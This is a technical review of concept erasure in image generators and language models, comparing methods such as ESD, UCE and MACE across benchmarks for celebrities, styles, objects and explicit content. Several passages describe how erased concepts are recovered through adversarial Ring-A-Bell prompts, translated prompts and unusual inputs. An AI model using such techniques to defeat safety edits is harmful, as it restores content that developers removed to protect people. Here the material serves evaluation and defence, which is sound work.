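# Why some concepts are harder to erase from generative models than others

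## How a concept is erased and how success is measured

Concept erasure, also called unlearning, means changing a trained generative model so that it stops producing one chosen thing but keeps its other abilities. The chosen thing, or target concept, can be a celebrity's face, a painter's style, a cartoon character, a class of object, nudity or, in a language model, knowledge useful for building weapons. The concepts the model should still be able to produce are called retained concepts.

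Developers have older ways of keeping such material out of a model's output. They can filter the finished images, but anyone who downloads an open model can delete the filter. They can also clean the training data and train the model again, which is slow and expensive. The makers of Stable Diffusion, the open image model used in most of the experiments discussed here, did this for version 2.0, which took about 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, gave versions 1.4 and 2.0 the same 4,703 prompts, and a nudity detector flagged 796 images from the older version and 417 from the newer one. Editing the weights of a finished model takes far less computation than retraining it.

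### From prompt to picture

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in small steps. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the training recipe compactly. Take a real image $x_0$ and blend it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

$t$ is the timestep, and $a_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so the blend at the last timestep is close to pure noise. The network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from the blend, the timestep and the caption. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, removes some of it and repeats, often for 50 steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a separate decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

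A text encoder turns each token in the prompt (a word or a piece of one) into a vector called an embedding. Because the encoder mixes context into every embedding, a word's meaning is also partly encoded in the embeddings of its neighbours. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the embedding of "puppy" with the end-of-prompt marker's embedding, and the model still drew a puppy.

The embeddings reach the image network (a U-Net, in Stable Diffusion) at its cross-attention layers. Each of these layers has two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, which turn the embedding $c_i$ of token $i$ into a key $k_i=W_kc_i$ and a value $v_i=W_vc_i$. Each patch of the partly generated image supplies a query $q$. The layer scores the query against every key, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. A patch whose query matches the key for "dog" therefore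 receives mostly the value for "dog". *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the step that gives words their visual meaning.

Other layers carry visual concepts too. In one comparison of two similar car pictures, self-attention, in which patches of the image exchange information, contributed car features whether or not the prompt contained the word "car", while the contribution of cross-attention depended on the word. An edit confined to $W_k$ and $W_v$ therefore leaves much of what the model uses to draw cars unchanged.

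Guidance is the last ingredient. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t,t)+s\,[\epsilon(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon(x_t,t)]$$

The guidance scale $s$ is greater than one, and the bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt moves the image. The early steps set a rough outline, so a portrait of Paul Walker starts as a generic face and becomes recognizable as him only later.

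### Training the model away from the target

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that the 2023 nudity comparison introduced, reverses the guidance direction and trains the result into the weights. Let $\theta^*$ stand for the original weights, which stay frozen, and $\theta$ for the copy under training. Let $c$ now be the text of the target concept. At a given step, write $n_\theta$ for the noise that the copy predicts with $c$ as its prompt, $n^*_c$ for the frozen model's prediction with the same prompt, and $n^*_0$ for the frozen model's prediction with no prompt. The training goal is

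$$n_\theta\;\to\;n^*_0-\eta\,(n^*_c-n^*_0)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the push. On the right stands the unconditional noise prediction minus a multiple of the concept's direction. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides. After training, the words "Van Gogh" steer the picture away from Van Gogh.

Gandikota and colleagues designed the formula to divide the original probability of each image $x$ by $P_{\theta^*}(c|x)^\eta$, so that the more recognisably an image shows the concept, the more probability it loses. Bayes' rule turns this division into a difference of noise predictions. The method needs no collected images, since the model being trained generates partly denoised images of the target concept and the frozen copy supplies the two predictions. Each erasure took 1,000 weight updates.

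Which weights to update is a separate choice. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and its designers recommend it for a named style, where the erasure should depend on the prompt. ESD-u trains the other layers, which suits nudity because it can appear in pictures whose prompts never mention it. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), however, describes ESD-u as training every parameter, so results reported as "ESD" in two papers may come from editing different parts of the network.

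### Rewriting the cross-attention weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) involves no training at all. The editor draws up a set $E$ of concepts to change and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve, and picks a destination for each member of $E$: "art" for a painter's name, or an empty prompt for "nudity". Write $W^{old}$ for a cross-attention matrix before the edit (either $W_k$ or $W_v$), $W$ for the same matrix afterwards, $c_i$ for the embedding of a concept in $E$, $c_i^*$ for its destination and $c_j$ for a concept in $P$. UCE finds the $W$ that minimises

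$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i-W^{old}c_i^*\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j-W^{old}c_j\|^2$$

The first sum sends the target's words to the destination's output, and the second holds the preserved words where they were. This is a least-squares problem, so the answer comes from one formula. With $v_i^*=W^{old}c_i^*$,

$$W=\Big(\sum_{E} v_i^*c_i^T+\sum_{P}W^{old}c_jc_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_ic_i^T+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

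The edit takes less than a minute. Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase 100 artists at once with little damage. The CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 31.3 to 30.1 on ordinary captions, but it dropped to 21.1 when they erased 500 artists. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeatedly solves a version of the same problem to produce a sparse matrix.

UCE targets only the text embeddings that the editor lists. Its equation does not cover other words that can produce the concept, or ways of producing it without words.

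Several other methods recur in the comparisons. Concept ablation (Kumari and colleagues), abbreviated CA or, in some benchmarks, AC, trains the model to treat the target as a broader "anchor" concept, so that a prompt for Grumpy Cat produces a generic cat. *Forget-Me-Not* (FMN, 2023) steers attention away from the target in the cross-attention layers. *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces SPM, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and inserts a very thin adapter, trained with one loss to erase the target and another to preserve everything else. MACE first applies a closed-form edit to remove traces of the target from neighbouring words, then trains a small add-on module for each concept and fuses the modules, for up to 100 concepts. Receler and AdvUnlearn both start from ESD and add adversarial prompts during training; AdvUnlearn usually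 edits the text encoder.

These methods date from 2023 and 2024 and were mostly tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are now old, but newer methods are still compared against them. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) adapts ESD, UCE, CA and MACE to Flux, a newer generator, for its comparisons. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) keeps UCE as a baseline but judges MACE unusable on autoregressive image models, which build a picture piece by piece and have no denoising schedule for MACE to work on.

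### The language-model version

A language model has no picture to steer, and the usual approach is further training on two sets of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose and the retain set contains a sample of what it should keep. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, write the general objective as

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{i\sim forget}[\mathcal L_{forget}(i)]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{j\sim retain}[\mathcal L_{retain}(j)]$$

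Each $\mathbb E$ is an average over examples from the named set, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to preservation. The retain loss is standard cross-entropy, which penalizes the model for giving the correct next token a low probability.

Several options were tried for the forget loss. Let $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. Gradient ascent flips the sign of the cross-entropy, so training lowers $\pi_\theta(y|x)$. SimNPO, a preference-optimisation loss, also lowers it, but corrects for the length of the answer and has a gradient that shrinks once the answer has become improbable. Refusal training instead raises the probability of "I don't know".

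### Counting what is left

The basic measure is the target rate, the fraction of images generated from prompts for the target in which a detector finds the target. The baseline rate is the same fraction for the unedited model. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured both rates for 33 concepts, using about 10,000 prompts per concept that a language model wrote from lists of attributes. Their baseline rates for Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranged from 0.628 for celebrities to 0.683 for characters and other intellectual property. In roughly a third of the unedited model's images, then, either the target was absent or the detector missed it.

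That is why a rate after erasure means little by itself. The share removed corrects for the starting point:

$$\text{share removed}=\frac{\text{baseline rate}-\text{rate after erasure}}{\text{baseline rate}}$$

Receler removed a larger share of not-safe-for-work content on the new benchmark's prompts than on I2P, an older prompt set, even though the rate after erasure was higher. The rate fell from 0.647 to 0.272 on the new benchmark, a 58 per cent reduction, and from 0.339 to 0.173 on I2P, a 49 per cent reduction.

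Detectors make more mistakes on some concepts than on others. Moon and colleagues used a celebrity detector with a reported accuracy of 98 per cent. For styles and characters they used a vision-language model that was right about 83 per cent of the time on test sets, so a gap of a few points between two painters is not worth explaining.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, addressed the detector problem by creating a dataset with more uniform styles. They applied 60 style filters from a commercial photo editor to every photograph in a set covering 20 kinds of object, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the results. A classifier then recognised the styles in generated images 98 per cent of the time, compared with 56.7 per cent for one they trained on real paintings. The dataset is less realistic, however, because a filter is far more uniform than a painter's life work.

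Their score for erasure, unlearn accuracy, is the fraction of images made from target prompts that the classifier does not assign to the target. (*Differential Vector Erasure* uses the same name for the classifier's accuracy on the erased concepts, so there a lower score is better.) Retain accuracy is the fraction of images of retained concepts that the classifier recognises correctly. After a style is erased, for example, in-domain retain accuracy is measured on other styles, and cross-domain retain accuracy on concepts such as dogs and horses. Retain accuracy is needed because a model that outputs only grey squares would have perfect unlearn accuracy.

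Benchmarks add further checks, among them synonyms, translated prompts, adversarial prompts and overall image quality. *eval-unlearn* (2026) standardises nine such metrics in one toolkit.

### Suppression and removal

A low target rate can result from either removal or suppression. Removal destroys the information the model needs to produce the target. Suppression stops the usual prompts from producing the target but leaves that information in the model, so differently worded prompts or a little further training may bring the target back.

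*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) defines removal and suppression slightly differently. Removal means taking away the influence of particular training data, and suppression means controlling outputs. Under this definition, retraining from scratch without the data is what the field calls the "gold standard" for removal. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman, retrain, and still get images that resemble Spiderman, because the model generalises from the remaining data. So even perfect deletion of the data doesn't guarantee what the model will output. Good outputs are also weak evidence about what the weights still contain.

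Refusal training can suppress a model's answers without removing the knowledge behind them. Krishnan and colleagues trained small language models on invented biographies, then taught them to answer "I don't know" to questions about some of the people. When they gave the same models the opening of a biography to complete, the scores never fell below 98 per cent. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, treats suppression as the pragmatic choice because true removal often means changing all the parameters.

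Erasure is easier to overestimate with images. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a diffusion model returns a coherent picture even for a nonsense string like "asdf hjasfk". So if an edited model produces a landscape when asked for a dog, it may have lost the ability to generate dogs, or it may still have that ability but no longer use it for that prompt. A classifier only detects whether the picture contains a dog. Searching for unusual inputs that still produce dogs can distinguish the two cases, and some supposedly erased concepts do come back.

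Another approach is to ask what real ignorance looks like. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, trained "retain-only" models on the *UnlearnCanvas* images with Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh left out. They then trained a base model on everything, erased one of the three styles from it, and measured how far the result lay from the retain-only model. Their distance, FADE, draws images from both models and asks how much less likely each image is under the other model:

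$$\text{FADE}=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_r}\Big[\log\frac{p_r(x|c)}{p_u(x|c)}\Big]+\mathbb E_{x\sim p_u}\Big[\log\frac{p_u(x|c)}{p_r(x|c)}\Big]$$

Here $p_r$ is the distribution of images from the retain-only model, $p_u$ that of the erased model, and $c$ the prompt. Zero means that the two behave identically. Besides ESD the team tested EraseDiff, SalUn and Scissorhands, three other methods that edit the weights. These are the results for Van Gogh:

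| Model | Unlearn accuracy | Retain accuracy | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, nothing erased | 0.00 | 0.98 | 108.2 |
| Retain-only model | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.92 |
| ESD | 1.00 | 0.72 | 209.4 |
| EraseDiff | 0.98 | 0.66 | 327.8 |
| SalUn | 0.26 | 0.94 | 216.9 |
| Scissorhands | 0.88 | 0.51 | 149.2 |

The FADE of 1.92 comes from comparing two retain-only models, trained without the concept, with different random seeds. The classifier gives ESD and a retain-only model nearly the same score, 1.00 and 0.99. By FADE, however, every erased model is further from the retain-only model than the unedited base model is, and the same holds for Monet and Picasso.

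The images show why. When prompted for a Van Gogh, the retain-only models consistently produced a wrong style across seeds, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds. The models edited with ESD and EraseDiff produced images with hardly any style. This is expected for ESD, because its training objective starts from the unconditional prediction and subtracts the concept. The lack of style also lets anyone who tries a list of painters work out which one the developer erased.

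This shows that a model can get a perfect classifier score and still behave quite unlike one that doesn't know the style, but not that the style is still in the weights. A model could in principle lose the style completely and also learn to respond to its name with bland images, which FADE would penalise. The image version of FADE is also approximate, because it uses denoising losses in place of likelihoods. And if the retain-only models started from the ordinary Stable Diffusion weights, as the base model did, they had very probably seen real Van Goghs in their first training, though not the benchmark's filter of that name.

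The study's language-model results need fewer caveats. Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to try to make a model forget 1 per cent of TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors. The benchmark's "forget quality" score, for which zero is ideal, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. Yet the model still gave some of the supposedly forgotten answers word for word. The metric scores paraphrased answers, and it fell to −31.05 when the researchers used the original wording instead.

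The target rate and the share removed therefore measure suppression at least, and removal only when other tests agree. They are still the measures available for many concepts under identical conditions, and they vary widely. In the benchmark by Moon and colleagues, UCE removed 99.8 per cent of the target for celebrities and 7 per cent for not-safe-for-work content, using the same base model and formula. What about a concept determines the result when the method is fixed?

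## Erasure results for people, characters, styles, objects and explicit content

Some differences between kinds of concept come from the prompts, the detector or the weaknesses of the unedited model, so they need checking before anyone explains them. The benchmark by Moon and colleagues is a good starting point because its baseline target rates are close together, at 0.63 to 0.68. It covers ten celebrities, ten painters, ten cartoon and game characters, and three kinds of not-safe-for-work (NSFW) content: nudity, violence and disturbing imagery. The team left out objects because they thought erasing something as general as a car was unrealistic. After erasure with UCE, the target rate was 0.001 for celebrities, 0.034 for characters, 0.363 for styles and 0.603 for NSFW content.

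The team put six other methods through the same test. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the weights alone and steers each denoising step away from a list of unwanted words. Selective Amnesia (SA) trains the model to draw a substitute, such as a middle-aged man in place of Brad Pitt, and penalises changes to the weights that matter most for everything else. It is also very slow: one SA erasure took about 476 GPU-hours, and one UCE erasure took a few seconds. These are the shares removed, in per cent, worked out from the category averages:

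| Method | Celebrities | Characters | Styles | NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | >99 | 95 | 43 | 7 |
| MACE | >99 | 93 | 69 | 47 |
| SA | >99 | 76 | 69 | 49 |
| Receler | 99 | 96 | 94 | 58 |
| SLD | 98 | 49 | 67 | 48 |
| CA | 96 | 52 | 35 | 32 |
| ESD | 86 | 93 | 85 | 47 |

NSFW content comes last for every method, but the margin varies widely. It is about one point for SLD and three for CA. With Receler, celebrities, characters and styles all lie within five points of one another, and NSFW content is 36 points further down. Celebrities come first for every method except ESD, whose edited models still drew Leonardo DiCaprio in 21 per cent of images and Emma Watson in 15 per cent. Characters come ahead of styles for every method except SLD.

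### How fair the comparison is

Moon and colleagues erased each celebrity, character and painter in a separate copy of the model, but they erased all three kinds of NSFW content together in one copy. They also gave CA about an hour for each celebrity and 15 minutes for each painter or character, so some of CA's lead on celebrities probably comes from longer training. (CA got an hour for NSFW content too, and still did worst on it.)

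The detectors differ as well. The team used the celebrity detector for celebrities, the vision-language model for characters and styles, and Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images, for NSFW content. The vision-language model sometimes identifies an artist's style partly from what a picture shows. One of the prompts for Édouard Manet describes the painter sitting at an outdoor café, and the detector counted an edited model's picture as a Manet partly because it showed a bearded man at a table in a garden. An edit could therefore remove Manet's brushwork completely and still fail on a prompt like that.

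These problems add more uncertainty to the middle of the table than to the bottom. In particular, a weak edit doesn't explain the NSFW result. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of a model's images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. SA's NSFW edit seriously damaged the model, raising its FID from 13.2 to 53.4, yet removed only half of the target. Moon and colleagues suspect that NSFW content is hard to erase because such a wide range of words can evoke it.

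Results also differ among the three kinds of NSFW content. Receler removed 68 per cent of nudity, 59 per cent of violence and 49 per cent of disturbing imagery. MACE showed the opposite pattern, removing 66 per cent of disturbing imagery and 23 per cent of nudity. UCE hardly changed the rate for nudity, which went from 0.515 to 0.514. When nudity is counted separately, it is no longer the hardest category for every method, since SLD removed a larger share of nudity than of characters, and CA removed a larger share of nudity than of styles. Part of the NSFW category's difficulty therefore comes from grouping nudity with two vaguer targets.

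Results for painters vary almost as much. UCE removed 64 per cent of Van Gogh and 16 per cent of Andy Warhol. All seven methods removed a smaller share of Warhol than of any of the other nine painters. Chance or one method's design is unlikely to explain this, but a quirk of the detector or of the Warhol prompts could.

The contrast between celebrities and NSFW content also holds under a deliberate attack. Ring-A-Bell searches for text whose embeddings lie close to the target's, even if the text makes no sense to a reader. With its prompts, every edited model generated the target celebrity in under 5 per cent of images, while the rate for NSFW content ranged from 0.36 with MACE to 0.78 with UCE. The baselines also differ (0.44 for celebrities and 0.80 for NSFW content), but by far too little to explain the gap.

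Translating prompts into Portuguese weakened CA's erasure of some celebrities. After CA, English prompts for Taylor Swift produced her in 2 per cent of images and Portuguese prompts in 49 per cent, although her name is the same in both languages. For Tom Cruise, the rate rose from under 1 per cent to 44 per cent. With UCE, Receler and MACE, average rates for celebrities in Portuguese were below 1 per cent.

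### Correcting for the baseline

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) is a wider comparison, testing five methods on 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists, 30 brand logos and 7 kinds of NSFW content, including hate and self-harm. Its score for erasing ability is the percentage of images in which a classifier does not find the target, so higher is better. Interpreting these scores requires more care with baselines.

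An unedited model also gets points on this measure whenever it fails to draw what the prompt names. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 5.7 for objects and 10.3 for celebrities before anyone has erased anything. For styles it scores 32.2, for NSFW content 47.1 and for logos 57.3. More than half the time, in other words, it doesn't produce a logo that the classifier recognises. If $S_0$ is the score before the edit and $S_1$ the score after it, the share removed is

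$$\frac{S_1-S_0}{100-S_0}$$

ESD scores 90.1 for logos, so the share removed is $(90.1-57.3)/(100-57.3)$, or 77 per cent. The table applies the same correction to every method for prompts that name the target. The first two columns show raw scores, and the rest show the percentage removed. FMN ran on Stable Diffusion 2.1, so its column uses that model's baselines.

| Kind of concept | Unedited score | ESD score | ESD | UCE | MACE | CA | FMN |
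|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles | 32.2 | 98.3 | 97 | 93 | 95 | 80 | 55 |
| Celebrities | 10.3 | 96.8 | 96 | >99 | 97 | 68 | 14 |
| Logos | 57.3 | 90.1 | 77 | 85 | 76 | 36 | 43 |
| Objects | 5.7 | 89.7 | 89 | 82 | 99 | 11 | −2 |
| NSFW | 47.1 | 80.5 | 63 | 29 | 65 | 23 | 1 |

For ESD, logos score slightly higher than objects before the correction, but objects are 12 points ahead after it. Styles and celebrities still score highest. NSFW content still scores lowest, now by a much wider margin, because more than half of its 80.5 points were there before the edit. The effect is even clearer for UCE, whose raw score of 62.4 for NSFW content corresponds to a share removed of 29 per cent.

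How hard objects are to erase compared with other concepts depends on the method. MACE removed nearly all of them, CA removed about a tenth, and FMN left them slightly more common than before. Wei and colleagues attribute MACE's result to the substitute concept they chose. They set MACE to redirect every object to "sky", which has nothing in common with a cat. UCE and CA redirected "cat" to "animal", and a picture of an animal may well be a picture of a cat. An object's score therefore depends partly on the choice of substitute, and an object with an obvious parent category can seem hard to erase because its substitute was badly chosen.

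UCE scores over 99 per cent for removing celebrities in both benchmarks, but for styles it scores 43 per cent in one and 93 per cent in the other. The base models are closely related versions of Stable Diffusion, so the prompts are the likelier cause of the gap. Wei and colleagues used a bare template, "a photo in the style of" plus the artist's name. Moon and colleagues used detailed prompts, such as one for a Paris street scene in Van Gogh's thick, heavy impasto. UCE edits only the listed name, so a word like "impasto" can still produce some of the style. The benchmarks also use different detectors, so this explanation isn't certain. Still, anyone who quotes a single figure for how well UCE erases styles should say which prompts were used.

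### Why celebrities look safe under descriptions

Wei and colleagues also used implicit prompts, which describe a target without naming it. They used ChatGPT to write short and long versions, such as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail" for a dog. To check that the descriptions made sense, they showed 94 of them to four native English speakers, who had to choose the right concept from five options. They chose correctly 91 per cent of the time for short descriptions and 93 per cent for long ones.

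When prompts are long descriptions of celebrities, this test gives very little evidence of whether an edited model has lost the face. UCE scores 99.7 and ESD 97.9, but the unedited model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, already scores 92.5. It can rarely turn an account of someone's career into the right face, so an edit has little to remove. Editing with CA made the result worse, as the classifier found the described celebrity in 10.8 per cent of images, up from 7.5 per cent for the unedited model.

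For objects, by contrast, the unedited model draws the object from a long description about 77 per cent of the time, so the test can measure erasure. The share MACE removes drops from 99 per cent when the prompt names the object to 62 per cent when it gives a long description. ESD drops from 89 to 50 per cent, and UCE from 82 to 66. MACE removes the most with names and UCE the most with descriptions, so the ranking of methods depends on the wording even for one kind of concept.

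The result for artists falls between these two. Given a long description, the unedited model produces the right style in only 11 per cent of images, and ESD removed 59 per cent of those. For NSFW content the unedited rate is 39 per cent, and ESD, UCE and MACE removed between 12 and 26 per cent of it. Descriptions are a real test of object erasure but almost no test of celebrity erasure, so the better raw scores for celebrities don't show that their erasure withstands descriptions better.

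The object scores have a further weakness: the classifier matched human labels less closely on images from edited models. The team labelled images of bicycles, backpacks, cats and fire hydrants by hand and compared the objects a person listed in each picture with those the classifier detected. Agreement, measured as the number of labels on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.97 for the unedited model and between 0.65 and 0.70 for models edited with MACE, UCE and ESD. The other two classifiers the team tested did worse on the edited models. The two sets of images aren't fully comparable, because the unedited images all came from prompts that named the object, while some of the edited ones came from descriptions. Agreement also covers every object in a picture, so it isn't the error rate for the target alone. Even so, a gap of a few points between objects and another category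 is too small to interpret.

### Styles against objects

*UnlearnCanvas*, the dataset of filtered photographs, allows a more controlled comparison because every image has both a style and an object. Zhang and colleagues used it to test nine methods, all discussed earlier except SEOT, which stores no new weights. In the table, "erased" is unlearn accuracy, "same kind kept" is in-domain retain accuracy and "other kind kept" is cross-domain retain accuracy, all in per cent.

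| Method | Style: erased | Style: same kind kept | Style: other kind kept | Object: erased | Object: same kind kept | Object: other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 99 | 81 | 94 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| UCE | 98 | 60 | 48 | 94 | 39 | 35 |
| Scissorhands | 96 | 80 | 43 | 81 | 81 | 68 |
| EraseDiff | 92 | 74 | 99 | 87 | 94 | 48 |
| FMN | 88 | 57 | 47 | 46 | 91 | 73 |
| SalUn | 86 | 90 | 95 | 87 | 96 | >99 |
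| SPM | 61 | 92 | 84 | 71 | 91 | 82 |
| CA | 61 | 96 | 93 | 47 | 90 | 82 |
| SEOT | 57 | 95 | 84 | 23 | 96 | 83 |

Seven of the nine methods erased styles more completely than objects. FMN had the widest gap, with 88.5 per cent for styles and 45.6 per cent for objects. SalUn erased the two nearly equally, and SPM did better on objects (71 per cent) than on styles (61 per cent).

The retain scores show that FMN's gap overstates how much harder objects are to erase than styles. After FMN erased a style, the model kept only 57 per cent of other styles and 47 per cent of objects, compared with 91 per cent of other objects and 73 per cent of styles after it erased an object. FMN seems to have damaged the model more in the style runs. ESD, UCE and CA show no such trade-off. Objects do worse than styles on all three scores, because these methods remove less of the target and more of everything else.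 With SalUn, objects do better on all three. Objects are therefore harder to erase with some methods, but this can't be a property of objects in general.

The dataset also favours styles in the comparison, because its uniform filters are easy for a classifier to recognise and perhaps easy for an edit to isolate. The number of classes has a small effect too, since any wrong label counts as a success. If an edited model produced unrecognisable images and the classifier picked at random from the 60 styles or the 20 objects, the score would be about 98 per cent for a style and 95 per cent for an object. That could explain a few points of the gap, but far from all of it for CA or SEOT.

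What the edited model draws in place of the erased concept can matter more. After ESD erased an object, the classifier usually labelled the result "Sea" or "Trees", because the pictures had no clear object and looked like waves or foliage. ESD scored unusually low when the object to be erased was the sea. The edited model may have drawn the same blank texture it drew for other erased objects, which the classifier then labelled "Sea" and counted as a failure. SalUn redirects each target to a random other concept, and its erased objects turned into 11 different things.

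The results for real painters' styles agree with those for the filters. In Wei and colleagues' results, ESD, UCE, CA and FMN all removed a larger share of styles than of objects when the prompt named the target. MACE, which redirects targets to "sky", is the exception.

### Newer generators

All of these figures come from versions of Stable Diffusion, and newer models are built differently. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, worked on FLUX.1-schnell, a 12-billion-parameter model. Most erasure methods adjust the network's prediction at each step of generation. Theirs compares only finished images. Let $F_\theta(x_T,c)$ be the image that the edited model makes from starting noise $x_T$ and prompt $c$, and let $\theta'$ stand for the original model. The loss is

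$$\mathbb E_{c\in R}\|F_\theta(x_T,c)-F_{\theta'}(x_T,\varnothing)\|^2+\beta\,\mathbb E_{c\in N}\|F_\theta(x_T,c)-F_{\theta'}(x_T,c)\|^2$$

$R$ is the set of concepts to erase and $N$ the set of neutral ones. The first term pulls the image for a target prompt towards what the original model generates with no prompt, and the second keeps neutral images as they were. Training backpropagates through every generation step to find which neurons to switch off, without retraining the weights.

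The team tested this method and five others on three objects (guns, knives and drugs), five superheroes, five art styles and nudity. EAP is another fine-tuning method, and FlowEdit is an image-editing technique the team added for comparison. The top row shows how often a detector found the target in the unedited model's images, and the other rows show the share removed, all in per cent.

| | Objects | Characters | Styles | Nudity |
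|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited detection rate | 100 | 100 | 37 | 64 |
| ESD | 22 | 19 | 89 | 66 |
| CA | 10 | 89 | 78 | 34 |
| SLD | 21 | 15 | 8 | 39 |
| EAP | 19 | 20 | 46 | 16 |
| FlowEdit | 22 | 85 | 86 | 16 |
| Neuron masking | 57 | 90 | 97 | 94 |

Zhang, Jin and colleagues write that all methods had more trouble erasing their objects because the objects are small, but their results don't quite support this. After erasure with ESD and SLD, the detector found the characters slightly more often than the objects, although superheroes aren't small in a picture. They also never varied an object's size, so size is only a guess at the cause, and three objects are too few to support a general rule.

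The style results again need to be compared with the baseline. FLUX produced a recognisable style only 37 per cent of the time before the edit, and SLD lowered that to 34 per cent, so it removed almost nothing. The detection rates after SLD were much higher for objects (79 per cent) and characters (85 per cent), but that doesn't show that styles were easier to erase. The team suggest that FLUX had already lost many art styles before release.

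Surprisingly, four of the six methods removed a larger share of nudity than of guns, knives and drugs, and ESD removed three times as large a share. This conflicts with the idea that explicit content is always the hardest target. The 94 per cent for neuron masking makes the method look better than it is, because the team chose its main settings by testing them on nudity. That objection doesn't apply in the same way to SLD or CA, which also removed a larger share of nudity than of the objects, though at lower rates.

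Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, moved to a still newer design. Z-Image Turbo treats the words of the prompt and the patches of the image as one sequence and passes both through the same weights. Ordinary fine-tuning to suppress a word therefore changes how the model draws everything, and in their trials the output collapsed into noise. Their fix adds a small trainable change $\Delta W$ to the weights $W$ but applies it only to the words:

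$$H'=HW+S_TH\,\Delta W$$

$H$ holds the whole sequence, and $S_T$ equals one for text tokens and zero for image tokens. A second component adjusts the balance between erasure and retention during training, so that erasure continues only while damage to retained concepts stays within a fixed tolerance. The older fine-tuning methods were then run in the same setup.

The evaluation covered ten entities such as a church, ten art styles and ten abstractions such as colour. On the classification measure, the unedited model scored 24.7 for entities, 33.6 for styles and 30.5 for abstractions, and Z-Erase lowered these scores to 23.1, 26.1 and 24.3. In eight of the nine methods, the score fell more for styles than for entities. The exception was DiT-Localization, which lowered the score for entities from 24.7 to 17.5 and for styles only from 33.6 to 31.2.

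The order is weak evidence of which concepts are harder to erase, though. The unedited model scores 25 on churches, so these scores can't be on the same scale as the detection rates from other benchmarks. If a picture without a church still scores about 20, the scores for entities had very little room to fall. The same goes for the team's test on celebrities, where the unedited model scored 33.9 and Z-Erase scored 23.5.

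Their results for explicit content are easier to interpret because they count detections. On the 4,703 I2P prompts, Z-Erase cut detections of nudity from 649 to 161 and of violence from 1,086 to 324, reductions of 75 and 70 per cent. UCE cut nudity detections to 157, although it had no effect in the benchmark by Moon and colleagues. The version adapted for this test also made the images much worse, raising the FID from 26.3 to 38.4. Neuron masking reduced nudity detections by only 42 per cent, compared with 94 per cent when its designers tested it on a different model, FLUX, with different prompts.

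### Which orderings hold

The most reliable difference is between celebrities and NSFW content. Two benchmarks cover both, one testing seven methods and the other five, and in all 12 comparisons the method removed a larger share of celebrities. Moon and colleagues erased the NSFW concepts together, but that can't fully explain the gap, because it also appears in *EMMA*, which has separate NSFW categories. The gap also doesn't depend on violence and disturbing imagery, because all seven methods in the seven-method benchmark were less successful at removing nudity alone than celebrities.

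Styles also rank ahead of NSFW content in all 12 comparisons. This ordering is a bit less secure, because it reverses for CA and for SLD on FLUX when nudity is considered alone.

Styles usually rank ahead of objects, as they do in four of five comparisons in *EMMA*, seven of nine in *UnlearnCanvas* and five of six on FLUX. The exceptions are MACE, SPM, SalUn and SLD, which work in quite different ways. Changing the destination word can also move an object from one end of the scale to the other.

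The other orderings vary across methods and benchmarks. Celebrities were easier to erase than styles for all seven methods in one benchmark, but for only two of five in the other. Characters were easier than styles for six of seven methods on Stable Diffusion, but styles were easier for four of six on FLUX. Objects were easier than NSFW content for ESD, UCE and MACE in *EMMA*, but harder for CA and FMN there and for most methods on FLUX. Because the same few methods recur in all these counts, 12 out of 12 is weaker evidence than 12 independent experiments would be. Still, a named person is consistently much easier to erase than explicit or violent content, and the obvious difference is that a named person is a narrower target.

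## Broad concepts and narrow ones

A target can be narrow in two senses, semantic spread and granularity. Semantic spread is the range of words, subtypes and images through which a concept can appear. Granularity is the level at which the developer chooses to define the target, from a whole class such as "vehicle" to a single combination such as a dog in one painter's style. For example, someone who wants a model to stop drawing cars can erase "vehicle", "car" or "red car", but none of these works quite as intended.

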